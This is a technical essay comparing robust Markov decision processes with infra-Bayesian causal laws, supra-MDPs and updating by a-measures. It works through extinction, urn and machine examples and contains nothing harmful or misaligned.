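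These figures rely on a large-sample approximation, which is rough when there are only two extinctions. Ou and Bi report a bound, valid for any sample size, on the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With 25 observations, that bound would allow a yearly chance of extinction as high as 0.42. Both methods use a 95 percent confidence level, but the second covers every state and action at once and uses no approximation, so its set is much larger.

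### Linking the actions within a state

So far, nature has chosen separately for every action in every state, an assumption called rectangularity per state and action. A weaker condition, rectangularity per state, keeps nature's choices in different states independent but allows its choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other.

In the earlier example with a good state and a bad state, the two actions are linked. If one leads to the bad state, the other must lead to the good one, so tossing a fair coin at each visit guarantees 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the planner gives each action its own set, nature can make both actions lead to the bad state, and the guarantee falls to zero.

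The Bellman equation for the per-state form has to let the agent randomise:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, and $P(a,s')$ is the probability that $a$ leads to $s'$. Ou and Bi explain the difference by when nature chooses the transition probabilities. With separate sets for each action, nature can choose after seeing the agent's action, so picking actions at random gives the agent no protection. In the per-state form, nature must choose before it sees the action.

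Randomising may be awkward in practice. Grand-Clément notes that a doctor would have to explain why they chose a patient's treatment at random. He also shows that the number of actions the agent needs to mix is never more than the dimension of the state's set plus one. The set in the example has one free parameter, so two actions are enough.

### Can the agent gain by remembering?

Suppose that in the same example nature must choose at the start which action leads to the good state, and cannot change that choice later. The agent can pick its first action by tossing a coin, see which state it reaches, and from then on take whichever action leads to the good state. This policy guarantees 4.29, close to the 4.74 the agent could earn if it knew the right action from the start. No stationary policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

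The advantage disappears if the set also contains every probability between the two extremes. Nature can then choose a model in which each action leads to the good state with probability one half at every visit. The agent has nothing to discover, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

Replacing a set by its convex hull made no difference for a single decision, but it matters over many steps, because averaging the transition probabilities of two models is different from being unsure which model is true. The averaged model in effect picks one of the two at random on every visit to a state. When an agent is unsure which of the two is true, the pick happens only once, at the start, and the agent can learn the result.

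Grand-Clément proves that for closed convex sets that are rectangular per state, some stationary policy always achieves the best guarantee. The order of moves doesn't matter: nature has a choice of transition probabilities so bad that an agent who knew it in advance could still earn no more than the guarantee. With separate sets for each state and action, the same is true even without convexity. This sits uneasily with a remark by Iyengar that stationary policies are not optimal against a nature that must keep to one choice. Remembering can raise the agent's reward when the true model is better than the worst one, but under these conditions it cannot raise the guarantee. (Learning from data needs a different standard of success.)

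### Why rectangular sets are pessimistic

Rectangularity lets nature combine extremes that never occur together. Suppose a tiger population must spend one year in the lowlands and the next in the highlands. In a wet climate the chance of extinction is 0.2 in the lowlands, because of floods, and 0.08 in the highlands. In a dry climate these figures are reversed. The managers don't know which climate they will get, but in either one the population survives both years with probability $0.8\times0.92=0.736$, so the chance of extinction is 0.264.

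A rectangular set that allows both values in both places includes the case of 0.2 in each, which cannot happen in either climate. The worst-case chance of extinction is then $1-0.8^2$, or 36 percent. If the managers could instead keep the population where it is, at a known risk of 30 percent, the robust planner would choose that, although moving is safer in both climates.

The links between states don't always matter. If drought raised the risk everywhere, nature's worst choice would be a severe drought in every state, and a rectangular set would give the same answer as a linked one. The answers can differ when the worst choice in one state is good for the agent in another.

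Dynamic programming cannot use the linked set in the climate example, because it finds nature's worst choice separately in each state. Grand-Clément proves the general result. The robust Bellman equation gives the right guarantee for every possible reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set is rectangular. For other sets one can still run value iteration, but the guarantee it returns may be lower than the true one, because it belongs to a larger rectangular set. (The same condition also bears on dynamic consistency, which concerns updating.)

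### Hard sets and some that are easier

Probably no algorithm can handle linked sets quickly in general. Ou and Bi credit J. Andrew Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem (2013) with proofs that solving robust Markov decision processes with general sets is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for many problems for which nobody has found one.

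Even working out the worst case of one fixed policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues based on the problem of finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once. The states are the cities, and the agent has no choices to make. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in the starting city. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the roads to delay the agent's return for as long as possible. Nature's choices in different cities are linked, because the probabilities of arriving in each city must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do.

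Under this rule, the average time to return to the start is at most the number of cities, $n$. The agent's reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can reduce it to that value only by sending the agent on a complete round trip. Computing the worst case is thus at least as hard as deciding whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The set in this proof is convex and has only simple linear constraints, so the difficulty comes from the links between the states.

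With linked sets, the best policy may also have to remember the past, and it may depend on where the agent was likely to start. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent certain to start in a given state should always take the first of two actions there. If it was equally likely to start in another state, it should take each of the two actions half the time.

Planning is computationally hard for linked sets in general, but planners can handle some of them. In 2016, Shie Mannor and colleagues proposed limiting how many deviations from the nominal model nature may make, an idea known as k-rectangularity. If the nominal chance of extinction were 0.14 in both the lowlands and the highlands, and nature could raise only one of them to 0.2, the worst case would be 31 percent. That is between the 26 percent of the linked set and the 36 percent of the rectangular one.

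Another approach, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from $r$ shared distributions, called factors. Each action in each state mixes the factors in known proportions, and nature chooses each factor from its own set. Two states that rely on the same factor then share its uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) solves such problems with a form of value iteration that keeps one number for each factor, the worst expected value of the next state under that factor. This is consistent with Grand-Clément's theorem, which concerns the usual equation, where nature chooses separately in each state. But the planner has to know the factors and their proportions, and planning may still be intractable for a set that fits neither pattern.

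### Sets of priors over the transition probabilities

A planner may know more about a probability than the range it lies in. The tiger managers might think that the yearly chance of extinction is very probably below 0.09, but be unable to rule out 0.2. A plain robust Markov decision process cannot use this belief, because it treats every model in its set equally.

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proposed a remedy in 2010, the distributionally robust Markov decision process. It treats the transition probabilities as random, and its ambiguity set contains distributions over them, which are priors in Bayesian terms. Xu and Mannor describe the set by nested ranges, each of which must contain the true values with at least a given probability.

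Suppose the managers are at least 90 percent sure that the chance of extinction lies between 0.08 and 0.09, and certain that it lies between 0.08 and 0.2. The worst prior puts 90 percent of its weight on 0.09 and 10 percent on 0.2. If nature makes a fresh draw from this prior every year, the average chance is $0.9\times0.09+0.1\times0.2=0.101$. That is just below the switching point of 0.103, so the managers should now do nothing. If their confidence fell to 85 percent, the average would be 0.1065 and they should manage.

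In this example the extra layer reduces to an ordinary robust problem with an upper limit of 0.101. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this reduction works for much more general sets, provided that the parameters of different states are independent. The ranges need not be nested, so a planner can describe a belief with two separate peaks, and can add information about means and variances. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the method did better than the nominal model, the plain robust model and Xu and Mannor's original version. The extra layer makes the planner less cautious about unlikely values in each state, but because the independence condition is again rectangularity per state, it still cannot represent a climate that links the lowlands to the highlands.

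## Is an infra-Bayesian agent a robust Markov decision process under another name?

An infra-Bayesian agent's planning problem is a robust Markov decision process if the agent can see which state it is in and its hypothesis gives each state and action a separate set of probabilities. The same equation then solves both problems. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also cover cases where the agent can't see the state, where nature's choices in different states are linked, or where no set of states is specified. Mainstream models also cover some of these cases.

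### An agent smaller than its world

The two theories address different kinds of uncertainty. Iyengar's robust planning handles errors in estimating a model. The true process is one of the models the planner could write down, and more data would shrink the set around it. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, consider an agent whose environment is the whole world, including the agent itself and perhaps other agents more complex than it is. No amount of data would give that agent an exact model, so they look for good behaviour that requires only that the environment have some properties that are easy to compute.

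In a 2021 interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained the difficulty in terms of computation. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent, and none can include the whole agent. A Bayesian agent therefore gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world has low computational complexity, and no evidence can change that probability. Putting a prior over the members of a credal set doesn't help, because the prior averages them into a single distribution that again makes definite predictions about everything. The credal set itself can leave part of the world unspecified, even a part that no computer could predict.

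### Causal laws

A credal set over coin flips is enough for an agent that only watches. An agent that acts also needs to know how its observations depend on its actions. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. Together with a policy $\pi$ it determines a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over infinite histories. A crisp causal law starts from a set $E$ of environments and maps each policy to a credal set:

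$$\Lambda(\pi)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in E\}.$$

"Crisp" means that the values are credal sets rather than sets of a-measures. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that minimizes the worst-case expected loss over $\Lambda(\pi)$.

Diffractor and Vanessa don't use the set $E$ itself as the hypothesis because two different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions 0 and 1 and then sees outcome 0 or 1, and $E$ contains an environment that always returns 0 and another that always returns 1. Adding an environment that copies the agent's action doesn't change the causal law, because either outcome could already follow either action.

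This example works because infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic. If the agent had a fair coin that nature could not read, and were rewarded when its action and the outcome differed, it could guarantee an expected reward of one half without the copying environment but zero with it. Infra-Bayesian theory doesn't assume such a coin. To randomise, an agent has to use a random number generator in its environment, and a hypothesis can allow for the generator being biased or read by someone else.

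### An ordinary prior over several laws

The agent will usually not know which law holds. It gives each law $\Lambda_i$ a weight $\zeta_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_i \zeta_i\ \max_{\nu\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\nu[L].$$

It averages across laws as a Bayesian would and takes the worst case within each law. Kosoy told AXRP that merging the laws into a single credal set gives the same answer. The merged set contains every distribution that can be formed by taking one distribution from each law's set and averaging them with the weights $\zeta_i$.

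Under Xu and Mannor's method in the previous section, tiger managers should protect the population if they are 85 percent sure that the yearly chance of extinction without protection is between 0.08 and 0.09, and otherwise know only that it is between 0.08 and 0.2. An infra-Bayesian agent could give weight 0.85 to a law with the narrow range and 0.15 to a law with the wide one. Never managing has a worst-case loss of 4.48 under the narrow range and 6.43 under the wide one, for a weighted average of 4.77. Always managing has a loss of 4.81, so never managing is slightly better. The advice differs because in the earlier calculation nature drew a new probability from the worst prior every year, whereas here one law holds from the beginning and the agent averages the long-run losses instead of the yearly probabilities.

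The usual justification for putting an ordinary prior over laws starts from an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses but is far too complex to compute with. The agent replaces each exact hypothesis with a simpler law that holds whenever the hypothesis does, and keeps the weights. The theory also allows a credal set of priors over laws. If the agent uses a single prior, Gilboa and Marinacci's complaint about arbitrary numbers still applies to the weights, but no longer to what the laws leave open.

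### The supra-MDP and its translation

Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend to newcomers over their own, defines the infra-Bayesian version of a Markov decision process (MDP). A crisp supra-MDP has states, a starting state, actions, a loss $L(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. It differs from an ordinary MDP only in that $T(s,a)$ is a credal set over next states instead of a single distribution. "Supra" refers to the supremum, which is the worst case when the agent counts losses. With rewards, the worst case is an infimum and the prefix becomes "infra". The sequence's example is the tiger population from the previous section, without the losses.

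| Robust Markov decision processes | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ | Credal set $T(s,a)$ |
| The function that assigns these sets | Transition infrakernel |
| Nature | Murphy |
| Nature's strategy | Copolicy |
| Robust MDP, rectangular per state and action | Crisp supra-MDP |
| Robust partially observable MDP | Crisp supra-POMDP |

Each state and action has its own credal set, so the model is rectangular per state and action. A copolicy can depend on the whole history, so nature may choose differently each time the agent returns to a state. Credal sets are convex and ambiguity sets need not be, but this makes no difference when each state and action has its own set.

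For a problem that ends at step $N$, Gelb's sequence computes the best policy backwards from the end. As displayed there, the recursion is

$$C(s,N)=\min_a L(s,a),\qquad C(s,n)=\min_a\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\theta}\big[C(s',n+1)\big].$$

The formula for $C(s,n)$ leaves out the loss at step $n$. Taken literally, it counts only the loss at the final step. The full form for discounted total loss is

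$$C(s,n)=\min_a\Big\{L(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\theta}\big[C(s',n+1)\big]\Big\}.$$

The missing term can change the decision. Suppose the tiger managers have one decision left before the final year, when the loss is 0 if the population survives and 1 if it is extinct. The displayed version favours managing because it leaves out the 0.2 loss from managing and compares only the chances of extinction, 0.06 with management and 0.2 without. The full version at $\gamma=0.9$ favours doing nothing, with a loss of $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ against $0.2+0.9\times0.06=0.254$ for managing. The omission looks like a slip, since the sequence defines the agent's goal as minimising total discounted loss. With the term restored, the recursion is Iyengar's, written with losses instead of rewards. It is also fast under the same condition, that the planner can quickly find the worst distribution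 in each credal set. If a set has finitely many corners, the planner only needs to check those.

The infinite-horizon results also match. Gelb's sequence credits Appel and Kosoy with a proof that, for finitely many states and actions and a discounted loss, some stationary policy is optimal. In the proof, an agent following any policy can switch at some point to the policy that is best from its current state without raising its worst-case loss, and repeating the switch leads to a stationary policy. This argument requires the worst case over whole histories to split into a worst case over the first $n$ steps and separate worst cases for everything that may follow. Iyengar's proof gets this split from rectangularity, and *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) credits him with showing that the agent needs no memory in this case.

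Sets that are rectangular only per state, where the agent may gain by tossing a coin, seem to be missing from the supra-MDP. But the toss can itself be an action. In the example where one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, "toss a fair coin and do what it says" leads to the good state with probability one half whichever way round they are. Its credal set therefore has only one member. If every possible mixture of actions counts as an action with its own credal set, the recursion becomes the per-state Bellman equation. There are then infinitely many actions, which Appel and Kosoy's proposition doesn't cover, but Grand-Clément's theorem on stationary policies does. (All this takes for granted that the coin is fair and that nature cannot read it.)

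Gelb's sequence describes a supra-MDP as a zero-sum game in which nature alone picks the transition probabilities, and cites papers on such games and on how to learn in them. It doesn't cite any papers on robust Markov decision processes, such as those by Iyengar or by Nilim and El Ghaoui, although Bovy and colleagues call the connection between those processes and stochastic games well established. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes taking Markov decision processes from classical reinforcement learning and generalising them to credal sets. Iyengar had already done this for fully observed states in 2005.

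### Merging states

An agent that cannot keep track of every state of a large process can treat several states as one. Suppose a machine is new, worn or broken. Each year it breaks down with probability 0.1 if it is new and 0.4 if it is worn. An agent that merges "new" and "worn" into "working" gives the merged state the interval $[0.1, 0.4]$ for its chance of breaking down. In general, let $c$ map each state to its merged state, and let $c_*T(s,a)$ be the distribution over merged states that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The merged model then has the credal sets

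$$\tilde T(\tilde s,a)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{c_*T(s,a): c(s)=\tilde s\}.$$

Any guarantee for the merged model also holds in the full one. Whatever condition the working machine is in, its chance of breaking down lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so the real machine never does anything that nature could not have done in the merged model. If a policy keeps the worst-case loss below some level there, it keeps the loss on the real machine below that level too. (This assumes that merged states have equal losses, or that the agent uses the highest loss among them.)

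*The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that merging states usually destroys the Markov property. A machine that has worked for five years is more likely to be worn than one bought yesterday, so its chance of breaking down depends on its history. The supra-MDP can allow for this because nature may choose a different breakdown probability each year and may base it on the past.

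Averaging is an alternative, but it can be too optimistic. If the agent uses a breakdown probability of 0.25 for every working machine, it expects a machine to survive two years with probability $0.75^2$, or 56 percent. A machine that is new in the first year and worn in the second survives with probability 54 percent, and one that was worn from the start with probability 36 percent. The credal-set model guarantees a survival probability of at least 36 percent, which is safe but very pessimistic for a machine that stays new, whose survival probability is 81 percent. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses averaging but limits the error by merging only states that behave alike. If every state in a cluster lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the state that the cluster was built around, the cluster's value differs from the true value of any state in it by at most $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$,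 where $c_R$ is the weight that the distance gives to differences in reward. But computing these distances requires detailed knowledge of the full process, whereas an engineer may know the range of breakdown rates without having modelled wear.

The merging result dates back to at least 1997, when Dean, Givan and Leach turned merged states into a model with intervals for its probabilities and rewards, in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (a conference paper reposted in 2013). Two states can share a block only if their rewards, and their chances of moving to each block, differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts from large blocks of states with similar rewards and splits them until every block passes this test. The machine's two working states would stay together at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and separate at $\varepsilon=0.2$.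 A worst-case form of value iteration then gives a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, and a theorem shows that the bound also holds for the original process. They had tried the method only on toy problems and called the evidence from these "of questionable value".

Dean and colleagues also note that the original process generally doesn't belong to the family of processes defined by their intervals, even though the bounds apply to it. Each process in that family has one fixed probability per transition, whereas a machine's transition probabilities change as it wears out. The supra-MDP lets nature vary its choices, so the original process does satisfy the merged hypothesis.

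A credal set can be tighter than a list of intervals. Suppose two states are merged. The first leads to a disaster costing 10 with probability 0.1 and never to a mishap costing 1, while the second leads to the mishap with probability 0.4 and never to the disaster. Otherwise the process stays where it is, at no cost. The worst expected cost over the credal set is 1. Separate intervals would also allow a 0.1 chance of disaster together with a 0.3 chance of mishap, for an expected cost of 1.3. But combining robustness with merged states was no longer new either. Marek Petrik and Dharmashankar Subramanian published a paper in 2014 on the benefits of robustness for approximating processes with merged states.

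The infra-Bayesian version differs mainly in how it uses the merged model. Dean and colleagues know the full process and shrink it to save computation. An infra-Bayesian agent may never have known the full process, and holds the merged model as a true but incomplete hypothesis about the world. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) does something similar in engineering, using interval models, with an adversary choosing within the intervals, to represent systems whose exact behaviour is unknown. The mainstream theory of merging is also still developing. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves a planning theorem for merged processes that covers discounted, total and average rewards together.

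### Hidden states

If the agent sees only an observation and not the state, the model becomes a crisp supra-POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. The supra-POMDP adds a function from states to observations and a credal set for the initial state. Gelb's sequence proves that every crisp supra-POMDP gives a crisp causal law and that every crisp causal law comes from a crisp supra-POMDP.

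In a supra-POMDP, a copolicy is a rule by which nature could pick from the credal sets after each history. Each copolicy, combined with the observation function, gives an environment, and the environments from all copolicies generate the corresponding law.

The other direction starts from the set of all environments $\mu$ compatible with the law, meaning that $\mu^\pi$ lies in $\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. A hidden state consists of one of these environments and the history so far. At the start, nature chooses any of these environments or any distribution over them. After that, each transition has a single known distribution, given by the chosen environment, and adds one action and one observation to the history. The agent sees only the latest observation. Converting a law into a supra-POMDP and back returns the original law.

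The construction moves all of the Knightian uncertainty into the unseen starting state, so it can handle links between states, which lead rectangular models to exaggerate the worst case. In the previous section's example of tigers in the lowlands and highlands, the hidden state can record whether the climate is wet or dry. Nature then has to choose one climate at the start, and the worst-case chance of extinction falls from the rectangular model's 36 percent to the correct 26.4 percent. Linked cases like this one show why not every crisp causal law comes from a fully observed supra-MDP.

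The models are equivalent in what they can describe, but this doesn't make planning easier. The hidden states include every compatible environment, usually infinitely many, and planning with hidden states is hard even when all the probabilities are known.

Mainstream researchers had studied robust POMDPs for at least five years before infra-Bayesianism began. Bovy and colleagues show that such models depend on details that don't matter when the agent sees the state. In their example, a delivery drone may drift off course. The probability of drifting is unknown but fixed if the cause is a dented blade, whereas it may change at every step if the cause is wind. Iyengar's result that the two cases have the same value no longer holds when states are hidden, because a nature that is free to change its choice can use what it has observed. In one of their small examples, the agent can guarantee $66\tfrac23$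 if nature's choice is fixed but only $65\tfrac12$ if it is not. The order of moves can matter much more. In another example, with a visible state but a non-rectangular set, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature commits before the agent acts and 30 if nature sees the action first.

Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier papers. In four of them, nature sees the action before choosing and can change its choice over time, while in the other two it commits at the start. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian in 2018, states the problem with a single fixed model but solves it with a method that lets nature keep changing. In a supra-POMDP, nature sees the action and chooses afresh each time, but the model can also represent a fixed choice by storing it in the hidden state. Bovy and colleagues similarly translate a robust POMDP into a game whose states record which of nature's choices have become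 fixed.

Compared with this work, the equivalence seems to be new in its generality. Bovy and colleagues begin with a finite set of states, whereas a causal law is defined without states, using only policies and the histories they may lead to. Gelb's proposition shows that any crisp law can be expressed using hidden states and a separate credal set for each state and action, even if its environments never settle into a pattern of repeating states. Conversely, robust POMDPs define causal laws, since each strategy available to nature defines an environment.

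Bovy and colleagues prove that the order in which the players commit to their whole strategies makes no difference when the problem has a fixed end, but they do not know whether this holds for discounted problems without an end. The theory of causal laws includes a narrower result, that for any crisp causal law with a discounted loss, some deterministic policy achieves the best possible guarantee. This is because the set of policies is compact and the worst-case loss varies continuously with the policy. A best policy therefore exists when nature chooses its strategy in response to the agent's policy, but the result does not show whether the agent would do better if nature had to commit first.

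Some infra-Bayesian hypotheses are more general than crisp laws. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes environments that predict what the agent will do, using supra-POMDPs built from supracontributions, which are more general than credal sets. The robust POMDPs that Bovy and colleagues classify use sets of ordinary probability distributions and have no equivalent of supracontributions.

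## How should a worst-case agent update on what it observes?

A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible history, so an agent that had found the best policy could follow it without updating. Most agents can't plan in that much detail, so they have to choose again as observations arrive, and their new choices may conflict with the old plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan that was best beforehand is still best after each observation. An agent with a single prior is dynamically consistent if it updates by Bayes' rule, but a maximin agent that applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set may not be.

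### A preference that reverses

One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the other two thirds are black and yellow in an unknown split. Let $p$ be the share of black balls, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The agent can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and a winning bet pays 1 dollar. The bet on red or yellow wins with probability $1-p$, which is 1/3 in the worst case. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 whatever $p$ is, so the agent prefers it.

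Now suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent, before it chooses, that the ball is not yellow. Under full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. The probability of red becomes $1/(1+3p)$, which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case probability of winning is now 1/3 for the bet on red or yellow and 0 for the bet on black or yellow, so the agent's preference reverses.

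The reversal is odd because both bets pay if the ball is yellow, so the choice only mattered if it was not. It also costs the agent money. An agent that will switch to red whenever it hears "not yellow" in effect holds the bet on red or yellow, which guarantees 33 cents in expectation. Refusing to hear the news and betting on black or yellow would guarantee 67 cents, so the agent would pay up to 33 cents to stay ignorant. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a similar urn in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* and point out that information can have negative value in this way when an agent isn't dynamically consistent.

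A Bayesian avoids the problem because an expected payoff is a sum over the colours. The yellow part is the same for both bets, so removing it and rescaling the rest doesn't change which bet ranks higher. A lower expectation can't be split into a sum this way. In the bet on black or yellow, a low share of black always comes with a high share of yellow, and the agent loses this hedge when it removes the yellow part.

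Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. Here that leaves $p=2/3$, so the probabilities become 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, and the agent keeps its original preference. But if a yellow ball pays nothing, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black 0 before the update, and they are worth 1/3 and 2/3 after it. Maximum likelihood updating then reverses the agent's preference, while full Bayesian updating would have kept it.

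Hanany and Klibanoff show why a cleverer rule of this kind doesn't help. Before the observation, the agent prefers black if yellow pays and red if it doesn't. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the choice between red and black is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the set and the observation must reverse one of these preferences.

### Allowing only rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's answer, published in 2003, was to require the set of distributions to be rectangular. In a robust Markov decision process, rectangularity means that nature's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. For updating, it means that if one distribution in the set supplies the probability of an observation, a second supplies the probabilities given the observation, and a third supplies the probabilities given its absence, then the set also contains the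 distribution that combines all three.

The worst case for the whole plan then splits into separate worst cases after each possible observation, as in Iyengar's proof of the robust Bellman equation. Improving the worst case after one observation never makes the whole plan worse, so the agent has no reason to depart from its plan.

The urn's set is not rectangular for the observation "not yellow". That observation has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no black balls, and given the observation, red has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. Combining these two probabilities gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. Before the observation, the bet on red or yellow is now worth 1/3 and the bet on black or yellow is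 worth nothing. This makes the agent consistent, but it knows that the bet on black or yellow has a two-thirds chance of winning.

Epstein and Schneider require the condition only for observations that the agent expects, in a sequence fixed in advance. If the agent expects to hear only whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and the agent can keep it. But their approach then doesn't cover an agent that hears "not yellow" instead.

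The same tradeoff appears in the earlier example of tigers that spend one year in the lowlands and the next in the highlands. One of the two places has an extinction risk of 20 percent and the other 8 percent, depending on whether the climate is wet or dry. Suppose that after the first year the managers could instead move the tigers to a reserve with a known risk of 15 percent. Beforehand, the highlands plan has a total risk of 26.4 percent in either climate, and the reserve plan has a worst-case risk of 32 percent ($1-0.8\times0.85$). After a year in the lowlands the managers still don't know the climate, so the worst-case risk for the highlands is 20 percent and they switch to the reserve. With a rectangular set, the highlands plan would have a worst-case risk of 36 percent, so the managers would choose the reserve from the start. They would be consistent but would follow the worse plan.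 Grand-Clément's theorem on the robust Bellman equation describes the same limit for planning.

### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set and has the agent remember more. In the form used by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built a small agent on this theory, an a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge 0$ is a scale and $b\ge 0$ is an offset. The value of a payoff function $f$ under the a-measure is

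$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and its lower expectation over a set of a-measures is the smallest such value. An ordinary distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$.

Let $L$ be 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the branches now excluded. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

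The infra-Bayesian update removes from each measure the outcomes that the observation rules out, and adds their expected payoff to that measure's offset. It does not rescale each measure separately to total 1, so the total that remains still reflects how probable the observation was under the original distribution.

In the urn, every distribution starts with offset 0. After "not yellow", the measure has weight 1/3 on red and $p$ on black. Either bet would have paid 1 dollar on yellow, so the offset is $2/3-p$. The two bets are now worth

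$$\text{red or yellow: }\ \tfrac13+\big(\tfrac23-p\big)=1-p,\qquad\quad \text{black or yellow: }\ p+\big(\tfrac23-p\big)=\tfrac23.$$

The worst cases are still 1/3 and 2/3, so the preference does not change. If yellow pays nothing, the offsets are 0 and the worst cases stay at 1/3 for red and 0 for black. With a single prior, the offset adds the same constant to every option, so the ranking is the same as under Bayes' rule.

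A final step rescales the whole set at once. Write $f\star g$ for the payoff that equals $f$ where the observation holds and $g$ elsewhere. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the updated lower expectation is

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{new}}[f]=\frac{\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f\star g]-\underline{\mathbb{E}}[0\star g]}{\underline{\mathbb{E}}[1\star g]-\underline{\mathbb{E}}[0\star g]}.$$

The result is an infradistribution. Leaving aside some technical conditions, an infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures under which a constant payoff of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has lower expectation 1. Only the term $\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f\star g]$ depends on $f$, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding whole plans before the observation. The update fails only if the denominator is zero, which happens when nothing that follows the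 observation can affect the worst case.

One of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, with the colours relabelled, shows that sets of ordinary distributions cannot do this in general. Three tickets all pay 1 on yellow:

| Ticket | Red | Black | Worst case beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

Suppose that after observing "not yellow" the agent holds a set of ordinary distributions in which the lowest probability of red is $\beta$. Ticket A is then worth $1+\beta$, B is worth $3\beta$ and C is worth 1.5. A is strictly better than C only if $\beta > 1/2$ and strictly better than B only if $\beta < 1/2$, so no set of ordinary distributions preserves the strict preference for A. The closest possible result is a three-way tie at $\beta=1/2$. A-measures preserve the strict preference because they keep the tickets' original values.

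When the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives the observation a positive probability, the offsets don't affect how the agent ranks its options. The value of a whole plan then rises with its worst-case value after the observation, whatever $g$ is, so the infra-Bayesian update gives the same ranking as full Bayesian updating. An infra-Bayesian agent in a rectangular robust Markov decision process can therefore forget the excluded branches. It needs a-measures for linked sets, such as those in the urn and tigers' climate examples.

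### Beliefs that depend on goals and plans

A drawback of this update is that what an agent believes after an observation depends on what it wants. Suppose the agent has heard "not yellow" and can choose between 90 cents for certain and a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the ball is red. If a yellow ball would have paid 1 dollar, the sure payment is worth 90 cents in the worst case and the ticket 33 cents, so the agent takes the money. If yellow would have paid nothing, the sure payment is worth $0.9\,(1/3+p)$ before rescaling, where $p$ is the unknown chance of black. That is 30 cents in the worst case, while the ticket is worth 33 cents whatever $p$ is, so the agent takes the ticket. The worst case for the sure payment is an urn with no black balls, where "not yellow" means "red". The agent therefore acts as if it were certain of red, even though the chance of red may be only one third.

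The payoffs also affect how much weight the agent gives to different hypotheses. An agent with an ordinary prior over several infradistributions updates each one and multiplies its weight by the denominator in the formula above. When an infradistribution is a single probability distribution, this denominator is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the urn with the unknown split and to an urn known to hold one third of each colour. After "not yellow", the weight of the unknown urn rises to 60 percent if yellow would have paid 1 dollar and falls to 33 percent if it would have paid nothing. Two agents with the same prior and evidence can favour different hypotheses because their goals differ.

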